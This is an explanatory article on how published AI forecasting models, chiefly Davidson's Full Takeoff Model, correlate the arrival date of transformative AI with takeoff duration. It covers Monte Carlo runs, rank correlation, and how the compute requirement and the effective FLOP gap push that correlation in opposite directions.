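# How arrival date and takeoff duration are correlated in published AI forecasting models

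## How a simulation links arrival date to takeoff duration

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters try to predict both when it will arrive and how long takeoff will last. Takeoff is the period between AI that already matters a great deal and AI that can do nearly everything, and a fast takeoff is a short one. Several published models simulate both the arrival date and the takeoff duration, and the two can be correlated. Here a positive correlation means that earlier arrival goes with a shorter takeoff, and a negative correlation means that it goes with a longer one. The sign matters to anyone planning around the forecasts because, under a positive correlation, earlier arrival would leave people less time to prepare and also less time to react once takeoff began.

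Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) in 2023. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code for the FTM and released its own Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) in 2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published the AI Futures Model in December 2025.

### Inputs and outputs

All three models rest on effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit of physical computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one elementary step of arithmetic on a chip. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, illustrated the idea with a FLOP that does as much with 2025 software as ten FLOP did with the software of 2020. For the largest training run, the biggest single computation that anyone devotes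 to producing an AI system, the FTM multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency, chip performance per dollar and spending, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. The simulation tracks each factor over time.

The modeller also has to estimate how much effective compute advanced AI requires. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which he called AGI, would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. AI able to perform 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, would take 10^32. The ratio between the two figures, called the effective FLOP gap, is four orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a factor of 10,000. The AGI training requirement strongly affects the arrival date, since AGI arrives when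 the largest training run meets it. Takeoff duration depends heavily on the gap. If effective compute grows by half an OOM a year on average, crossing four OOMs takes eight years.

That division leaves out feedback. In the FTM, once AI has automated some tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms and enlarges the economy that pays for them, so effective compute grows faster as takeoff proceeds. With Davidson's best guesses, the full simulation gave a takeoff of about five years.

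Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) has a similar loop but treats investment differently. Davidson assumed growth rates for AI spending, whereas in GATE a hypothetical planner chooses spending to maximise the long-run welfare of a representative household. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) concentrates on the automation of AI research itself, including research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It originally set the effective compute needed for full automation of coding by extrapolating a benchmark of coding ability, whereas the other two models based their requirements on comparisons with the brain and with evolution. Effective compute is a convenient simplification. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project called the notion of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

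### From one run to many

With every input fixed, a simulation of this kind produces one arrival date and one duration. But nobody knows the inputs. Davidson, for example, considered gaps from about one to eight OOMs plausible. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this uncertainty by running the model many times, each time with inputs drawn at random from stated distributions. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 such draws for the FTM. The AI Futures Project also samples its parameters. GATE is deterministic, according to Epoch AI's documentation, so one set of inputs gives one path, and the user changes the inputs to see another.

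The raw result of a Monte Carlo simulation is a long list with one row per run. The list below is invented and has only five rows. Models A and B have the same five arrival dates, and the same five durations occur in both.

| Run | Arrival date, both models | Duration in Model A (years) | Duration in Model B (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2040 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2043 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2047 | 3 | 3 |
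| 4 | 2055 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2070 | 9 | 1 |

Models A and B both have a median arrival date of 2047 and a median takeoff duration of three years, but early arrival goes with a fast takeoff in Model A and a slow one in Model B.

A marginal distribution describes one output regardless of the other. Models A and B have identical marginal distributions, so summarizing the dates or durations separately can't distinguish them. A conditional distribution describes one output among runs selected by the other. For example, among runs where AI arrives before 2045, takeoff lasts one or two years in Model A and five or nine in Model B. The joint distribution gives the probability of each pair of date and duration, so computing it requires keeping the two values from each run together. The joint distribution determines the marginal and conditional distributions, but the two marginal distributions alone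 are not enough to determine the joint one.

The FTM results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, lists the percentiles for each output in a separate column, so a row does not describe any single run. In the median row, AI can automate 20% of tasks in 2038.3 and 100% in 2043.3, five years later, but the median duration is 2.9 years. Both figures can be correct because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians, and because Davidson counted durations only for runs that reached full automation by 2100, while the dates cover all runs.

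A reader who disagrees with a model's dates needs the joint distribution to see how different dates would change the forecast. Suppose a reader thinks early arrival is more likely than the modellers do, and doubles the weight of the two earliest runs in the invented table. The median takeoff duration falls from three years to two in Model A but rises to five in Model B. In 2026, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project did something similar with real runs, adjusting the length of individual takeoffs and then reweighting every run to match a personal forecast of when AI would automate coding. This produced a new forecast for a later milestone, which separate percentile tables could not have provided.

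### Pearson and rank correlation

A correlation coefficient summarizes the joint distribution as one number between −1 and +1. The Pearson coefficient is the covariance of the two outputs divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how closely the points of a scatter plot fit a straight line. For the invented runs, it is almost exactly +1 in Model A. In Model B it is only −0.82 because the points lie along a curve, even though a later date always comes with a shorter duration.

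Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces each value with its rank, so that the earliest date becomes 1 and the next becomes 2, and then applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. It is +1 for Model A and −1 for Model B. If the longest takeoff in Model B were fifteen years instead of nine, the Pearson coefficient would weaken to −0.70, but the rank correlation would still be −1.

This makes rank correlation the better choice for takeoff durations, which have a lopsided distribution. No takeoff can last less than zero years, but a few last decades. In the FTM's main set of runs, the median was 2.9 years, the mean 5.1 and the 99th percentile 28. A few very long takeoffs can therefore dominate a Pearson coefficient. Rank correlation is also the same whether duration is measured in years or in logarithms of years, so the analyst doesn't have to make an arbitrary choice between them. However,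 it doesn't measure the size of the difference in duration. A rank correlation of +1 is compatible with early takeoffs being a week shorter than late ones, or ten years shorter.

### Where the correlation comes from

There are three ways for a correlation between date and duration to arise, and a single model can contain all of them.

The most direct link is a parameter that affects both outputs. In the FTM, a lower AGI training requirement brings arrival forward and also limits how wide the effective FLOP gap can be, which tends to shorten takeoff. Other parameters create the opposite correlation. For example, widening the gap while holding the training requirement fixed lengthens takeoff but brings AGI sooner, because weaker systems start helping with research earlier. The correlation across thousands of runs is the net effect of all such parameters and depends on how widely the modellers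 let each one vary.

Modellers can also impose a correlation between two inputs when they draw the samples. If one input affects only the date and another affects only the duration, drawing them independently leaves the outputs uncorrelated. If high values of both tend to be drawn together, the outputs become correlated, even though no equation in the model connects them. Davidson imposed several input correlations, including a medium one between the training requirement and the gap. The AI Futures Project linked the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. There may be good reasons for these choices, but the resulting correlation between date and duration is only as reliable as the modellers' judgement about the inputs.

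The remaining source is bookkeeping. Let takeoff start at date S and last D years, with S and D independent, so that knowing when takeoff starts gives no information about how long it will last. If the modeller records the arrival date at the end of takeoff, that date is S + D, and the duration is now part of the date. The covariance of S + D with D is just the variance of D, and the variance of S + D is the sum of the two variances. It follows that

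corr(S + D, D) = sd(D) / √(var(S) + var(D))

where sd is the standard deviation, var is the variance (the standard deviation squared) and corr is the Pearson coefficient. With a standard deviation of 10 years for the start date and 5 years for the duration, this is 5/√125, or about 0.45. A scatter plot of these runs would show a visible upward slope with no causal link between when takeoff starts and how fast it goes. The effect fades when durations vary little compared with start dates: reduce the standard deviation of D to one year and the correlation drops to 0.10.

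Measuring arrival by the end of takeoff instead of the start can also reverse the sign of its correlation with takeoff duration. Suppose the standard deviations are still 10 and 5 years, and later starts go with somewhat shorter takeoffs, at a correlation of −0.3. The correlation between end date and duration is then about +0.2.

If the end date, rather than the start date, were independent of duration, longer takeoffs would have to begin earlier, and the start date would have a correlation of −0.45 with duration for the same standard deviations. Neither date is a neutral choice, so a claim about correlation means little unless the reader knows which milestone supplies the date.

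### The models and their milestones

The models mark the beginning and end of takeoff at quite different points, and their authors have published different kinds of output.

| Model | Published | Start of takeoff | End of takeoff | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | June 2023 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks | Joint: a scatter plot of date against duration. Marginal: percentile tables |
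| GATE | March 2025 | Any share of tasks the user picks | AI can automate all tasks | Single runs, and a tool for running more |
| *AI 2027* models | April 2025 | Superhuman Coder (SC) | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Marginal distributions from separate models of date and takeoff |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025, updated 2026 | Automated Coder (AC), or SC in comparisons with *AI 2027* | ASI | Marginal distributions, and a written statement about runs filtered by SC date |

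In the FTM, AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the workflow would be profitable and would take organisations less than a year once they made it a priority. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it. Neither condition requires anyone to have deployed the AI, so the FTM's duration is based on what AI could do and gives little direct information about when AI would affect the economy.

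The SC is the somewhat more demanding of the two coding milestones. The AI Futures Project defined it as an AI that can match, on its own, the workforce of an AI company whose coders are all as good as its best one, each working 30 times as fast and each copied 30 times. An AC only has to replace a company's entire coding staff. An ASI is far more capable than either. On nearly every kind of cognitive work, it must beat the top human performers by twice the margin by which they beat a typical professional.

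A three-year AC-to-ASI takeoff and a three-year FTM takeoff are therefore different events. The FTM's takeoff ends when AI matches human professionals across cognitive work, while the AI Futures Project's ends when AI far surpasses the best of them.

Whether the bookkeeping effect applies also depends on the choice of milestone. The horizontal axis of Davidson's scatter plot is the year in which AI could readily automate 100% of tasks. That year marks the end of takeoff, so it already includes the takeoff duration. In its statement about filtered runs, the AI Futures Project selects runs by the date of SC, where takeoff begins, so the bookkeeping effect cannot account for a positive correlation there. The effect would return if one sorted the same runs by the date of ASI.

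## What the Full Takeoff Model's 10,000 runs show

Of the three models, only the FTM has a published scatter plot of arrival date against takeoff duration. Davidson also published percentile tables for two sets of runs, the second with a much lower AGI training requirement. His commentary and the two tables suggest that the correlation is positive, and that it is weaker for takeoff in AI research than for takeoff in the wider economy, but they don't give its size.

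### From spending to automation and back

The FTM is an economic growth model that moves forward in short time steps. Each step begins with the effective compute of the largest training run, which depends on spending, hardware and software.

Spending on the largest training run depends on how much the world spends on AI chips and what fraction of their computing power goes into that run. In 2023, Davidson thought developers could increase that fraction by three or four orders of magnitude, though he expected that only one or two would still be possible by 2030. Investment surges at a point he called "wake-up", when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, global spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the fraction used for the largest run climbs quickly until it reaches a cap.

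Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, he estimated a return of only 1.25 doublings and called the data behind it massively uncertain. But cumulative spending on software research grows much faster, so hardware and software improve at similar rates. After wake-up, and before any help from AI, software efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years. FLOP per dollar doubles every three years at first, then faster.

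In the model, the effective compute of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can perform. The model interpolates between the requirements for 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. With the best-guess inputs, automation starts at 10^30 FLOP and reaches half of all tasks at about 5 × 10^33 FLOP. A shortage of chips to run the AI rarely holds automation back. Davidson's best guesses imply that by the time someone trains the first AGI, there will be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of it.

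Automation then feeds back into growth. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes the model's core as three production functions (equations that calculate output from inputs) for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. All three have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), so a fixed parameter controls how far plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another.

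A simplified version without capital shows how much automation can raise output. Suppose AI takes over a share x of all tasks. Human workers move to the remaining tasks and can do 1/(1 − x) times as much of each. AI at least keeps pace on its own tasks, so total output rises by the same factor. If AI labour then becomes unlimited, output rises further, but the tasks that still need people hold it back. The upper limit is

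maximum gain in output = 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ is the substitution parameter, which is negative when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Davidson's best guess was ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating half multiplies it by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters by between 4 and 64. The same formula applies to research, with progress per year in place of output.

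The full model is less explosive because machines and equipment perform a fixed share of tasks, which neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no extra capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, computing power for experiments plays the role of capital.

The output of each step determines the capital, compute and automation available in the next, while labour and general productivity follow preset paths. Switching off AI automation lengthened the best-guess takeoff from five years to about 12. Most of the acceleration comes late. Across the Monte Carlo runs, the median doubling time for software fell only from 2.9 to 2.4 years between ten and five years before full automation, but was down to 0.2 years in the final year. A measure of takeoff that starts early therefore includes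 more of the slow period.

### How Davidson drew the runs

Davidson based the AGI training requirement on a distribution from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train the human brain. Davidson raised the requirement by one order of magnitude because his milestone was harder than Cotra's. He also cut the probability that AGI needs more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%. The resulting median was about 10^36 FLOP.

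Each of the other inputs had a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. "Aggressive" means favouring a fast takeoff, even if the same value delays AGI, as a narrow effective FLOP gap does. Davidson also correlated some of the inputs and redrew samples that implied AI could already automate too much.

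Rerunning the public code today might not reproduce Davidson's tables exactly. The instructions for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, treat the three values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, but in Davidson's account no draw falls outside the range. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* also gives different medians from the results tables, with arrival in 2045 rather than 2043.3 and a takeoff of 3.6 years rather than 2.9. It may refer to an earlier set of runs.

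### The scatter plot

Davidson plots the year of full automation on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows takeoff duration, measured as the number of years from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to full automation. If earlier arrival goes with faster takeoff, the points should rise from left to right.

Davidson's commentary supports that reading, although it concerns how difficult AGI is to develop, not when it arrives. He wrote that there is a "strong relationship" between difficulty and takeoff speed, and plotted the two against each other. When AGI is easier to develop, takeoff is shorter in expectation, because the effective FLOP gap is smaller and developers cross it faster. Easier AGI also tends to arrive sooner, which implies a positive correlation between arrival date and duration. But this correlation is inferred from how each relates to difficulty, and other inputs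 can weaken it.

Some of the upward slope is also unavoidable, partly because arrival is dated by the end of takeoff and partly because the simulation starts in 2022. AI is still far short of automating 20% of tasks at that point, so a run that ends in 2027 can't have a takeoff longer than five years. A tenth of the runs reach full automation by 2029.6, which limits their takeoffs to 7.6 years. That is the 80th percentile of duration among all runs that finish by 2100, so none of the earliest tenth can be among the slowest fifth. Late runs can have longer takeoffs, but the upper left of the plot has to be empty whatever the economics of takeoff.

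Davidson's summary gives no correlation coefficient for the plot. Epoch AI's code includes a command for running the Monte Carlo simulation, which would produce the dates and durations needed to calculate one. But the instructions don't point to a saved copy of the original 10,000 runs, and the repository has no packaged releases. The rank correlations tab in the accompanying spreadsheet contains settings for the inputs, not results.

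In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer of the draft report asked for the correlation, across all the Monte Carlo runs, between each parameter and both takeoff speed and arrival date. Davidson's analysis of which parameters matter most varies one parameter at a time and holds the others fixed. By that test, the AGI training requirement has the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap. The reviewer objected that this result could be misleading if a parameter's effect depends on the values of the others. The requested correlations would have been a useful check on the explanation in terms of difficulty, but they would not have measured the correlation between date and duration, since two outputs can each correlate with the same input and only weakly with each other.

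### Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude

Davidson's rerun of the analysis is the other main piece of evidence. He acknowledged that a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP was high compared with some other estimates, so he used a distribution centred on about 10^31 instead. The table gives the results of both sets of runs. "Economy" is the time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the general economy, and "AI research" is the same interval for tasks in software and hardware research.

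| Percentile | Full automation, main runs | Full automation, rerun | Economy, main runs (years) | Economy, rerun (years) | AI research, main runs (years) | AI research, rerun (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 2024.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
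| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | 28 | 20 | 30.7 | 24.2 |

These dates are forecasts from 2023 and are now of historical interest. The 1st percentiles of the two sets were late 2024 and late 2025, and AI had not automated all cognitive tasks by either date. The runs are still useful for showing how the model responds to the change.

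Lowering the requirement brought median arrival forward by almost ten years, from 2043.3 to 2033.7. Median takeoff in the economy fell by about 40%, from 2.9 years to 1.7, and every other percentile in the table fell too. This is good evidence that a lower training requirement causes both earlier arrival and faster takeoff in the FTM. However, the requirement limits the gap, so the rerun almost certainly had smaller gaps as well.

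We still can't calculate a correlation from the table, because each column is a separate marginal distribution. Comparing the two sets shows only how the medians change when the whole distribution of requirements shifts. The correlation in the scatter plot depends on how date and duration vary together within one set, where the other inputs also vary and could strengthen the pattern or partly cancel it.

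Davidson pointed out that the FTM ignores delays between developing AI and deploying it. Longer delays would hold back the contribution of early systems, which would make AGI arrive later and, by his measure, slow down takeoff. If the length of those delays is uncertain, including them should make the correlation more positive. He also gave some probability to a sudden jump in capabilities, which could produce a fast takeoff even across a wide gap. Such a jump could happen early or late, so it might weaken the correlation. His personal forecast allowed for both deployment delays and a sudden jump, and its range was wider than the simulation's. For takeoff in the economy, his 10th percentile was 0.3 years, compared with 0.8 in the simulation, and his 90th was 20 years, compared with 12.5.

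### Takeoff in the economy and in AI research

For tasks in AI research, the rerun had a much smaller effect. Median takeoff fell only from 4.3 years to 3.7, or about 14%. The 20th percentile stayed at 2.2 years and the 10th rose from 1.6 to 1.7, a trivial change given rounding, even though the training requirement dropped by a factor of 100,000. Only the slower takeoffs became much shorter, with the 90th percentile falling from 14.6 years to 9.1.

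The two measures differ mainly in their starting points. Many runs are set up so that AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy in these runs, it has automated most research tasks and progress is already very fast. The economic measure therefore misses much of the slow early period, while the research measure starts when people still do most of the research. In the main runs, the median date for automating 20% of research tasks is 2036.7, compared with 2038.3 for 20% of tasks in the economy. The median dates for full automation are less than six months apart.

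This explains why takeoff in AI research takes longer, but it doesn't fully explain why the fastest research takeoffs did not get faster in the rerun. One possible reason is a shortage of chips. Davidson noted that if AGI took less than about 10^28 FLOP to train, developers might not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much. The rerun contains more of these cases because its median training requirement is only three orders of magnitude above that level. In these cases AGI would arrive early, but there would be less AI labour to speed up the last part of takeoff.

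The results suggest that the correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration depends on how takeoff is measured. Lowering the requirement shortened economic takeoffs across the whole distribution. It also shortened slow AI research takeoffs but barely changed fast ones, so early arrival might be little help in predicting whether a research takeoff will last one year or two. Confirming this would require run-level data, because the runs with the fastest tenth of takeoffs in one set may differ from those in the other.

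Other measures are also reasonable. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in AI's impact on the world. He measured the impact takeoff by how long annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He also considered the ratio between successive doubling times of GDP, so a two-year doubling after an eight-year one would count as a fast takeoff. He found ratios harder to think about than years, but thought they avoided "pretty arbitrary" start and end points.

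In the main runs, the rise in GDP growth took a median of 2.4 years, and AI took a median of 2.1 years to go from doubling the world's cognitive output to multiplying it tenfold. The measures may correlate differently with arrival date, even though their medians are fairly close. GDP, for example, depends heavily on physical capital and can lag well behind what AI can do.

### The 2025 recalibration

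By early 2025, the growth rates in the FTM's original inputs were clearly too slow. One forecaster updated the interactive version with newer data from Epoch AI. In that data, the physical computation used in large training runs was growing by a factor of four to five a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Together, these rates meant that effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original.

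The second change lowered the AGI training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32, a drop of almost four OOMs. The forecaster estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and put the most advanced of them at about 10^27 effective FLOP. Under the FTM's best guesses, about six OOMs separate automating 1% of tasks from automating all of them, and starting from 2.5% gave the new requirement. The 2.5% estimate was a judgement based on benchmarks and interviews with researchers, and the forecaster considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

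The update started from the interactive model's single best-guess path, which reached full automation in 2040, a few years before the Monte Carlo median. Faster growth alone moved that date to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. After allowing for uncertainty across scenarios, the forecaster's overall estimate was about 2030.

Takeoff also became shorter. The forecaster reported that "crunch time", the period from when AI can automate a small but significant share of work to full automation, fell from about four years to two or three. Going from 20% to 100% automation took four to five orders of magnitude of effective compute under both sets of inputs, so takeoff must have shortened mainly because effective compute grew faster over that range. AI reached 20% automation in 2036 in the original version and in 2026 in the updated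 one.

Like Davidson's rerun, the recalibrated model produced an earlier arrival and a shorter takeoff, although the date changed far more than the duration. This is weaker evidence of a correlation, because it compares single paths and includes no new set of 10,000 runs. The forecaster's aggressive and conservative scenarios can't substitute for such runs, because they pair early arrival with fast takeoff largely as a result of the inputs the forecaster chose. The aggressive scenario combined rapid growth in effective compute with only 4.5 OOMs between 1% and 100% automation, and the conservative one combined slow growth with eight.

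## Why the compute requirement and the automation gap pull in opposite directions

When Davidson lowered the AGI training requirement, AGI arrived earlier and takeoff was shorter. The effective FLOP gap also varies between the FTM's runs, and if the requirement stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner. Variation in the requirement therefore raises the correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration, while variation in the gap lowers it.

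The cause of a fast takeoff therefore matters for planning. *Takeoff speeds report* lists several things that a fast takeoff would cut short, including the time to respond to clear warnings and to do safety research on systems that resemble dangerous ones. People at least get extra years before takeoff begins if it is fast because the gap is narrow, but not if it is fast because AGI is easy to develop.

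### The effect of a lower requirement

Davidson gave two reasons why a lower requirement shortens takeoff as well as bringing AGI sooner.

One reason is that the compute requirement limits the size of the automation gap. In 2023, Davidson thought that scaling up the best AI of the time 300-fold, to about 10^27 effective FLOP, would not be enough for it to readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. If so, the 20% threshold lies above 10^27, and the gap between it and a requirement of 10^36 is less than nine orders of magnitude. With a requirement of 10^31 the gap is less than four, and with 10^29 it is less than two.

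The argument also works in reverse. In his strongest case for a slow takeoff, Davidson suggested inferring from evidence of a wide automation gap that the compute requirement must be high. Both versions of the argument link wide gaps to high requirements, so long takeoffs tend to go with late arrival.

The other reason is that developers cross the gap faster when AGI is easier to develop, because they still have room to raise the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips. Leaving out any help from AI, Davidson estimated that the effective compute of the largest run would grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share was rising and about 0.4 OOMs a year once it reached its cap. (He also described the share as tripling every year, which would put the first figure closer to 0.9.)

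If AGI is easy to develop, takeoff begins while the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, and much of this rapid growth therefore happens during takeoff. If AGI is hard to develop, developers use up most of the room to increase that share before takeoff begins. The table below applies Davidson's two growth rates to a narrow gap and a wide one. It is a simplified calculation that leaves out AI automation and was not produced by the FTM.

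| Room to raise the share when takeoff begins | Time to cross a two-OOM gap (years) | Time to cross a four-OOM gap (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| One OOM | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| Two OOMs | 2.9 | 5.7 |

Davidson's version of this calculation assumed one OOM of room to raise the share. It gave about eight years for a four-OOM gap but only two or three for a two-OOM gap, so halving the gap more than halved the duration. The two mechanisms therefore reinforce each other, because a low requirement both keeps the gap small and leaves more room to raise the share. Davidson attributed most of the Monte Carlo takeoffs of under a year to this combination and to cases where AI had automated much of AI research before takeoff began.

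Hardware limits could strengthen the pattern. In a separate post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson noted that chips might be near the limits of current technology by the time AI could automate 20% of tasks. This is more likely if AGI is hard to develop and takeoff starts late.

Davidson also gives his personal probabilities in the post, based on the simulation and adjusted for its limitations. With a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, he put about 25% on a takeoff of less than a year and 50% on less than three years. With a median of 10^31, these rose to about 40% and 70%.

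Davidson found it hard to make the FTM produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless the compute requirement was at least 10^38 FLOP. He argued that AI progress was already fast and would probably speed up once AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks. If ten more years of such progress did not produce AGI, it would have to be far harder to develop than 20% automation, which was itself well beyond the AI of 2023.

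One critic of the FTM objected that takeoff could last more than a decade even if AGI needed only a modest amount of compute. Easy tasks might be simple to automate while a shortage of high-quality data held back the rest, and investors might then lose interest. Davidson acknowledged that the FTM has no input for data and that takeoff could be slower if good data were slow to accumulate. The link between the compute requirement and takeoff duration is therefore strongest if compute is the main constraint.

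### The effect of a wider gap

With the compute requirement at 10^36 FLOP, widening the automation gap from four orders of magnitude to six lowers the 20% threshold from 10^32 to 10^30 FLOP, so AI reaches it with a training run a hundred times smaller. Takeoff starts earlier and lasts longer because it has more orders of magnitude to cover.

A wider automation gap also brings AGI sooner, because AI starts contributing to its own development earlier, when more of the work remains to be done. Davidson guessed that by the start of takeoff, AI would have automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research on a conservative view, speeding up that research about 1.3 times. On a somewhat aggressive view, it would have automated 40% of those tasks, speeding up the research about 1.8 times. With a wider gap, useful AI also attracts investment earlier.

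*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that, with the compute requirement fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years. Davidson found this by trying different settings in the FTM, so the figure describes how the model responds to one input and is not a statistic from the 10,000 runs.

The start of takeoff moves even further than the end. If full automation comes three years later and takeoff is two years shorter, takeoff begins five years later. Variation in the automation gap therefore creates a negative correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration, whether arrival means the start of takeoff or the end.

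A simplified model with two growth rates shows where a figure like this could come from. Suppose effective compute grows by v OOMs a year until AI can perform 20% of tasks. Davidson found that AI automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, so let growth during takeoff be 2.5v. If AGI is R OOMs beyond today's largest training run and the gap is G OOMs, then

takeoff duration = G / (2.5v)

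time until AGI = (R − G) / v + G / (2.5v)

If the growth rate is v OOMs per year, widening the automation gap by one OOM makes takeoff start 1/v years sooner and last 0.4/v years longer, so AGI arrives 0.6/v years sooner. Each extra year of takeoff therefore corresponds to AGI arriving 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 years sooner, whatever the value of v. This matches Davidson's figure of AGI arriving three years sooner for two extra years of takeoff.

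The close match is partly luck, because in the FTM AI starts helping before it can perform 20% of tasks, and growth isn't constant before or during takeoff. But the calculation shows that the trade-off depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. If AI multiplied the speed of progress by 1.5 instead of 2.5, an extra year of takeoff would bring AGI forward by only six months, and if AI gave no help, the gap would have no effect on the date.

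The gap may also limit how long takeoff lasts in very late runs. Davidson thought that for AGI not to arrive by 2060, the requirement would probably have to be high and the gap narrow, although poor returns to research could also delay it. If he was right, narrow gaps should be more common in the latest runs than their high requirements alone would suggest. Some of these runs could then have fairly short takeoffs, which would weaken the positive correlation.

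### Changing both inputs at once

Davidson also published arrival dates for three combinations of requirement and gap, alongside dates from Cotra's biological anchors model, which has no feedback from AI automation. The 20% threshold in the table is the requirement divided by the gap. The dates are forecasts from 2023.

| AGI training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap (OOMs) | 20% threshold (FLOP) | Full automation in the FTM | Transformative AI in Cotra's model |
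|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 10^30 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 10^32 | 2044 | 2050 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 10^33 | 2050 | 2062 |

Davidson changed both the compute requirement and the automation gap from row to row, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the requirement. The requirement rises by six orders of magnitude from top to bottom, but the 20% threshold rises by only three. Partly capable AI therefore has more time to help when the requirement is higher, which offsets some of the delay.

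A straight line based on the compute requirement alone fits all three FTM dates exactly, with AGI arriving two years later for each additional OOM. But Davidson wrote in the same passage that a wider gap brings AGI sooner if the requirement is fixed, so the two years combine the delay from a higher requirement with the speedup from a wider gap.

The two-rate model gives a rough estimate of each effect. If v is 0.4, an extra OOM of requirement delays AGI by 2.5 years, and an extra OOM of gap brings it forward by 1.5 years. Together, these effects give a delay of six years between the first two rows, which matches the table, but only 4.5 years between the last two.

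The last row may also contain a misprint. Davidson listed the difference between the FTM and Cotra's model as eight years in that row, but the dates are 12 years apart.

The table has no takeoff durations, but the gap widens along with the requirement, so later dates in these examples should go with longer takeoffs. That pattern comes from Davidson's choice to pair high requirements with wide gaps. If he had kept the requirement at 10^36 and varied only the gap, later dates would have gone with shorter takeoffs.

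### Which inputs matter most

By moving each input in turn from its conservative to its aggressive value, Davidson concluded that these seven matter most for takeoff speed, in descending order:

1. The AGI training requirement.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which determines how much faster progress becomes when research effort doubles.
4. The returns to software research.
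5. How much easier it is to automate cognitive tasks in AI research than in the general economy.
6. How much the cognitive tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

The compute requirement ranks first even though this test holds the automation gap fixed. It must therefore affect takeoff speed by changing how quickly developers cross the gap, for example by leaving more room to raise the share of chips.

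The anonymous reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought the gap was probably the FTM's most important input, and Davidson's post also called it probably the biggest determinant of takeoff speed. These judgements don't necessarily conflict with the ranking, because an input's rank depends on both how much takeoff changes per OOM and how many OOMs separate the input's conservative and aggressive values. The gap could have the larger effect per OOM and still come second if its range spans fewer OOMs.

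The ranking doesn't show whether an input makes the correlation more positive or more negative, and the top two inputs have opposite effects. It also doesn't measure effects on the arrival date. Allowing AI to think for longer ranks last, but including it made Davidson's best-guess arrival date about five years earlier. He thought it could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more. The reviewer, who had seen a draft in which this option was off by default, thought Davidson should turn it on because the outputs were so sensitive to it.

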